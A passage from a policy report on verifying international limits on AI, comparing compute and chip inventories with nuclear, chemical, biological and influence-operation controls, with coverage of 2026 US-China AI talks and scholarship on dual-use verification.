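Nuclear material also gives off radiation, which inspectors can measure. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from their warheads. Environmental sampling can reveal enrichment years after it took place. By contrast, unless somebody kept a record, inspectors cannot tell by examining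 a chip whether it was used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

A fixed limit on chips also becomes less strict over time, because better training methods can produce more capable models with the same hardware. Eight kilograms of plutonium, by contrast, will matter as much in ten years as it does now. Chips are similar enough to uranium to justify keeping an inventory of them, but it would be much less effective than a uranium inventory.

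### What a count of operations does not reveal

A treaty based on training compute would not show whether a model could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or with influence operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations might produce a model that could help with all four or one that refused to help with any. The number of operations shows how much work the chips did, but not what data the developer used or how it refined the model afterwards.

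Some harmful models would not need a large training run. The small Llama model that proved so persuasive in Hackenburg's experiments took about 250 of the example's chips for 90 days. Inspectors looking for groups of 5,000 chips would have no reason to notice it.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even if inspectors can prove a run stayed below a limit, somebody has to show separately that the limit makes people safer. A treaty could instead require developers to test every large model for its ability to help with weapons before releasing it widely. A sealed part of a chip could run the test using only code that both countries had approved, which would hide the weights from the tester and the questions from the developer.

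Such a check might prove that a developer had run the right test on the right model, but the test itself could still be poor. Scher and Thiergart point out that the science of such tests is still young. The best questions may also be secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration could not tell even Anthropic everything it knew, and it would presumably share much less with China. An agreed test might therefore be weakest on the nuclear route, where governments guard their knowledge most closely.

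### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. They asked for seven visits a year, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three. The two sides also disagreed about how the inspections would work. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors.

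Daley observes that both numbers were political judgements about what balance of doubt and spying a government could accept, and that neither came from a scientist. He draws three warnings from this and other cases.

Coe and Vaynman argue that evidence of a state's compliance also reveals its secrets. To check the size of a training run, a monitor may need to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The same information shows how quickly a country could gather its computing power in a crisis and which sites do military work.

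Daley's second warning is that better monitoring can mean better spying. AI can find a forbidden run in a mass of data, but it can also work out a laboratory's schedule from a series of harmless-looking reports. The inspected country has to consider what a rival with better AI might learn from the stored data in five years.

The third warning, from the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, is that technical experts can estimate how likely a method is to catch a cheat, but politicians decide whether that is good enough. During the test ban debates, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but nobody knew how practical it was. Supporters stressed the difficulty, while opponents treated any remaining chance of cheating as a reason to reject the treaty.

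Daley's main argument is that these problems make one another worse. A country that fears spying shares less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the treaty in the rival country use that doubt to demand stronger proof. Stronger proof requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. AI speeds up the cycle by making the data more revealing and old limits obsolete sooner.

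The historical evidence is stronger for each step than for the whole cycle. The missile talks are even a counterexample, because satellites could count silos, which made agreement easier. Agreement on AI might also become easier if countries physically separated training sites from other data centres. But negotiators might also repeat the compromise of 1963 and cover only the data centres visible from outside. Such an agreement would be weak if 5,400 chips could soon do the work of 32,000.

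To slow the cycle, Daley wants monitoring systems that separate proof of compliance from all other information. The inspected country should be able to check what a system collected, what it kept and who received it. Engineers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but not in a full system facing a hostile government. Daley also suggests that both countries test the methods together before they negotiate. Scientists did such joint testing for a later ban on nuclear tests, but the work took two decades.

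Monitoring must also be fast. In the example, the weights would be complete after 90 days, and the developer could copy them the same day. If a country needed four months to arrange an inspection, it would learn what had happened too late to prevent it.

Daley assumes that both countries want warning more than they want to surprise each other. A country that expected a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to agree. Hatz's review describes a discouraging precedent, the Baruch Plan, which was the American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. Beijing could easily see a treaty based on counting chips the same way.

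### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI but not to inspect each other. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their official statements. The main difference is that the American statement calls AI "super intelligence". The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

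Arms control specialists call arrangements like this confidence-building measures, because they reduce risk through openness rather than limits. The channel needs no inspectors and exposes few secrets, which probably helped both governments accept it. But it depends on governments reporting their own accidents, and they would be least willing to report one that involved a secret project. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

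On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. In the long run, this could help verification more than the channel, because a treaty that required tests would need both sides to accept the same ones. In September, though, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

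When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work. The agreement would be very hard to verify, because a rival watching a missile launch cannot see whether an officer approved it.

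AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Restrictions like these could make verification easier by keeping most chips in a few countries, so that fewer governments would have to take part. But Bessent said that China had ordered few of the best Nvidia chips it could still buy, because it was trying to build its own. The more chips China makes, the more an inventory of chips would depend on China letting inspectors into its factories. The article does not mention whether the AI dialogue held its planned November session.

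## The four routes compared

Compliance is easiest to check for nuclear weapons, followed by chemical weapons, biological weapons and then influence operations. This order holds at least when the possible violator is a state and the aim is to catch it before it uses the weapon.

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Item that can be controlled** | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Listed chemicals and the plants that make them | Orders for synthetic DNA; access to the best AI models | Accounts, money and airtime |
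| **Trace of a violation** | Missing material, stray particles, large plants | Residues, munitions, unexplained stocks | Little in the laboratory; some records at its suppliers | Public posts; private payment and log-in records |
| **Distinguishability** | Low for plants, high for the material | Low for most plants, high for nerve agents | Low | Low |
| **Integration** | Low | Low in armed forces, high in industry | Low in armed forces, high in industry | High everywhere |
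| **Who can observe** | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Inspectors and national authorities | DNA companies, AI companies, defectors | Platforms, AI companies, journalists |
| **What inspection exposes** | Little outside the nuclear programme | Some trade secrets | Valuable trade secrets and gaps in biodefence | Private messages and journalists' sources |
| **How soon harm follows use** | At once | Minutes to hours | Days to weeks, and it may spread | Weeks to years, if at all |
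| **How surely others can attribute it** | Usually well for a missile, less well for a smuggled bomb | Well for the chemical, more slowly for the culprit | Often poorly; it may look natural | Sometimes to an operator, less often to a government |
| **What AI changes** | May help to hide a plant; does not supply material | Helps with design and planning; production remains | Helps with planning; effect in the laboratory uncertain | Does most of the work except finding an audience |

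### What there is to find

Nuclear inspectors can learn a great deal by counting one scarce material, while chemical inspectors have to judge whether a factory's stocks make sense for its business. Quantities reveal little in biology, where the scarce things are services, such as custom DNA synthesis and access to the most capable AI models. Influence operations need only text and a place to publish it.

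Nuclear and chemical programmes tend to contaminate their surroundings, which leaves evidence for investigators. A biological laboratory can destroy its cultures, and the companies that served it may then have better evidence than the laboratory does. The material an influence operation produces is public from the start, so investigators mostly have to find out who paid for it.

Enriched uranium and sarin are easy to identify from a sample, but a plant that makes either may look ordinary. Inspectors therefore do best when they can search for a substance. Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) point out in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An AI inspector would have to judge whether a capability was dangerous. Investigators of biological research and propaganda already have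 a similar problem, because they may agree on what they have found but disagree about its purpose.

How much confidential information an inspection exposes depends largely on how widely the technology is used in the civilian economy. Nuclear technology has few civilian uses, chemistry and biology are used in much of the economy, and communication is used in all of it. An inspector would therefore learn the least at a reactor and the most at a messaging service.

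International staff do much of the checking on the nuclear and chemical routes. According to Leklem and Maheshwari, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, while the OPCW has about 100 people enforcing its treaty. Countries in bilateral treaties nearly always inspect each other, but this would be unmanageable among 190 countries. A neutral body's findings are also harder to dismiss as politics. Outsiders still matter on these routes. In 2002, for example, an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work, as Wasil and colleagues recount. Private companies own much of the useful evidence on the biological and influence routes.

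The delay between use and harm affects attribution. A nuclear explosion kills at once, and radar or satellites can usually trace the missile that carried the bomb. If someone smuggled the bomb in, investigators would have to compare the debris with samples of known material. Nerve gas works within minutes, so witnesses can often say which aircraft was overhead. An infection takes days to appear, and by then the victims have travelled and the outbreak could plausibly be natural. Opinions change for so many reasons that investigators may identify the sponsor of an influence operation without knowing whether it had any effect.

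AI supplies knowledge and labour, which the four routes need in different proportions. It helps most with influence operations, where staff used to be a large part of the cost, and least with a nuclear programme, which still has to obtain uranium.

### How Vaynman and Volpe code the technologies

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) rated each technology high or low for distinguishability and integration, with separate integration ratings for the armed forces and the civilian economy. Their dataset covers only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, so it has no entry for influence operations. The closest entry is cyber weapons, which are programs that break into computers or disrupt them.

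| Technology | Distinguishability | Military integration | Civilian integration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Low | Low | Low | Agreements with intrusive inspections |
| Chemical | Low | Low | High | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Biotechnology since 1953 | Low | Low | High | Treaty without inspections |
| Cyber weapons | Low | High | High | No arms control agreement |

All four routes have low distinguishability, so in this coding only integration explains why some are easier to check than others.

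The nuclear cases mostly support the coding. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they did not mention a wider military risk. Inspections also made West Germany somewhat safer, because Moscow could see that the country was not building a bomb and so had less reason to attack. Iran's experience since 2025 fits less well, because low integration does little to reassure a government whose enemies want to bomb the nuclear plants themselves.

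Chemical technology and biotechnology have identical ratings but very different treaties. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference to the state of each industry. By the 1990s, chemical companies used well-known processes with relatively few secrets, and domestic regulators already inspected them. The companies helped negotiators write procedures to protect the secrets they did have. Biotechnology companies were still making discoveries that competitors would have liked to see, and they strongly opposed inspections.

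This explanation is convincing, but it depends on how much a visitor could steal, which the ratings leave out. Vaynman and Volpe also had to judge whether military or commercial concerns mattered more in each case when they already knew how the negotiations had ended. On secrecy and speed of change, today's AI companies look much more like the biotechnology companies than the chemical ones.

The dates also fit this explanation poorly. Vaynman and Volpe rate biotechnology's civilian integration as high from 1953, when scientists discovered the structure of DNA, but they also say its uses multiplied only after 1973, when researchers could modify the genes of living organisms. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. Its drafters may have anticipated the problem, but integration explains the failure of the inspection talks in 2001 better than it explains the original treaty.

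If influence operations deserve the same ratings as cyber weapons, they belong in the dead zone. The deadlock at the UN fits that placement well. The 1936 broadcasting treaty fits it less well, because its main weakness was the lack of an agreed definition of a violation, a problem that neither property covers.

Vaynman and Volpe also gave quick ratings to some technologies outside the dataset. They rated communication high for both distinguishability and integration. That rating may fit military radios but not influence operations, whose staff use the same phones and accounts as everyone else. They rated semiconductors and high-performance computers low for distinguishability and high for integration, but did not count these as evidence for the dead zone because governments had never had much reason to limit them. Governments may have a reason now, so a serious attempt to negotiate limits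 on AI chips would be a good test of the theory.

Politics may matter more than either property. In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026) scored verification in 31 agreements on a scale from 0 to 100, giving most weight to the number of checks and the depth of inspectors' access. START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, scored 58.69. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran scored 48.82 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82. On average, treaties on high-risk weapons scored only 14 points more than treaties on low-risk ones, and Miars and colleagues attributed the exceptions to the politics of the negotiations.

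The exact scores depend on weights that Miars and colleagues chose, but the history supports the same conclusion. Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined 128 agreements in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. New START, which let Americans and Russians inspect each other's long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor in sight, even though missiles had not become harder to distinguish from space rockets.

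### Military value, horror and feasibility

CNAS first asks whether governments want a limit. Governments weigh a weapon's military value against its horror, which includes the suffering it causes, the civilians it kills and the instability it creates. If they want a limit, success depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armed forces can follow it, whether others can verify that they do, and how many countries have to take part.

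Nuclear weapons are horrific but uniquely useful, so the countries that have them keep them and try to stop others from getting them. Chemical weapons have some military value, if only because soldiers who fear gas have to fight in masks. CNAS judges that, for most governments, the suffering they cause and the risk of retaliation outweigh this value. But that risk does not protect people who cannot retaliate, as the attacks on Syrian civilians showed.

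Biological weapons should be the easiest to give up, because many governments have seen little military use in them and the taboo against poison and disease is very old. This helps explain why 189 countries have joined the treaty banning them, even though it has no inspectors. But if AI made these weapons more predictable, and so more useful to militaries, some governments would want the ban less just when others had more need to verify it.

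CNAS does not assess influence operations, but they would do badly on nearly every criterion. They are cheap, governments can use them in peacetime, and they cause no visible injuries. A ban on propaganda would be less clear than a ban on gas, because people would argue over whether each broadcast counted. Many governments and private firms would also have to comply.

Influence operations therefore rank last on both tests, but the tests have different first places. Nuclear material is the easiest to check, while chemical and biological weapons are the ones most governments are willing to give up entirely.

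CNAS also notes that a government could change an AI system's software after inspectors left, much faster than it could build missiles or an enrichment plant. This matters on all four routes. For example, the owner could replace a model with a different version the day after inspectors confirmed that it refused to help with weapons.

### If the violator is a small group

Nuclear weapons also rank first for small groups, although in that case guards at existing stocks do more to prevent proliferation than treaty inspectors do.

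Chemical and biological weapons differ less in ease of detection when the attacker is a small group rather than a state, and their order may reverse. Chemical inspectors mostly visit plants that handle reportable quantities, and a small attack may not involve such a plant. A novice attempting a biological attack probably depends on a commercial DNA supplier and another company's AI model, and both companies can see what the customer requests. A state might need neither. A small group's biological attack can therefore be easier to detect in advance than a government's, but only where companies screen orders and monitor use. Even if biological attacks were easier to detect than chemical ones, they would not be less worrying, because a missed one could do far more harm.

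Influence operations are also easier to police when a private group runs them rather than a state. A court can order the group's bank to hand over records, and a platform can close the group's user accounts without starting a diplomatic dispute. The gap between the top and bottom of the ranking is therefore narrower for small groups than for states.

### If AI supplies knowledge but not material

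Suppose a secret weapons programme needs both knowledge and material, and its chance of success in a given period is its chance of getting one multiplied by its chance of getting the other. Suppose also that AI raises the chance of getting the knowledge from 10 to 50 per cent. If the chance of getting the material is 10 per cent, the programme's chance of success rises from 1 to 5 per cent. If the material is easier to get, with a 40 per cent chance, it rises from 4 to 20 per cent.

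AI has multiplied the chance by five in both cases, but the effect on monitoring is very different. Suppose that the effort costs almost nothing and the weapon is worth five times as much as the deal. In Coe and Vaynman's formula, the effort's chance of success, λ, then sets the chance τ with which a watcher must notice it unfinished:

τ ≥ 4λ ÷ (1 − λ)

| Chance of getting the material | Detection needed before AI | Detection needed after AI |
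|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 21% |
| 40% | 17% | 100% |

Monitoring might detect 21 per cent of secret efforts, but nobody could guarantee that it would detect them all. Under this test, the order of the routes stays the same but the gaps between them widen. Nuclear weapons depend most clearly on scarce material, chemical weapons are in the middle, and biological weapons are closer to the second row. An influence operation needs an audience but no special material.

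The fivefold gain is only an illustration. A gain of about 1.4 times, the estimate for novices in the 2025 laboratory trial, would raise the requirement in the second row only from 17 to 24 per cent.

### If the check comes after use

Some violations are much easier to prove once someone has used the weapon. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. Vaynman and Volpe see this as a way around the dual-use problem, since governments could watch for attacks instead of monitoring factories.

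Investigating after a weapon has been used is more valuable on the chemical route than on the nuclear one. A nuclear attack would be obvious, and a network of 337 monitoring facilities exists to detect even secret nuclear tests, but after an attack on a city, the evidence could only help to decide whom to punish and perhaps to prevent another attack. After a chemical attack, investigators can often establish what happened, and a single attack seldom does all the harm the attacker intended, so proof may help to deter the next one.

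Influence operations no longer rank last, because their content is public and journalists can expose the sponsor during the campaign. Biological weapons probably rank last instead. Doctors might treat patients for weeks before anyone suspected an attack, and a contagious disease would keep spreading during the investigation. Some attacks are obvious, like the anthrax letters of 2001, but a government that wanted to hide its role would have a strong reason to make an outbreak look natural.

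### Which control suits each route

Material accounting suits nuclear weapons because the material is scarce, measurable and necessary, though finding undeclared plants also takes environmental sampling and intelligence.

Industry inspection suits chemical weapons because companies already keep records of what they make, which inspectors can compare with what is in the plant. Challenge inspections are the weak point because governments tend not to request them when the suspect has a powerful patron, as Leklem and Maheshwari observe. Leklem and Maheshwari propose that under a future AI treaty, anomalies in monitoring data should trigger inspections automatically. The OPCW's members could adopt a similar rule for large, unexplained gaps between trade figures and declarations. This would cause some unnecessary inspections, but these do less damage than false accusations by rivals.

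Preventing biological weapons calls for both supply screening and monitoring by AI companies. A DNA synthesis company sees the sequence and the customer, while an AI company may see the plan, so each can catch things the other would miss. Governments still depend on intelligence and defectors to detect a state laboratory that needs neither company.

Someone also has to inspect the AI companies, and qualified people are expensive. Leklem and Maheshwari estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A public inspectorate would have to pay far more than existing ones do, or borrow staff from the industry it inspects.

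The practical controls on influence operations are exposure and attribution. A group of countries could agree on common standards of proof and publish joint findings without waiting for consensus at the UN. Tefera and colleagues recommend a similar approach for autonomous weapons, based on the treaty against cluster munitions. That treaty's supporters set a deadline, allowed decisions by vote and included campaign groups, and 111 states signed. The United States, Russia and China did not, and they would probably stay out of a pact against covert impersonation too. But its members could still expose a Russian or American operation, because they would not need access to either country's territory.
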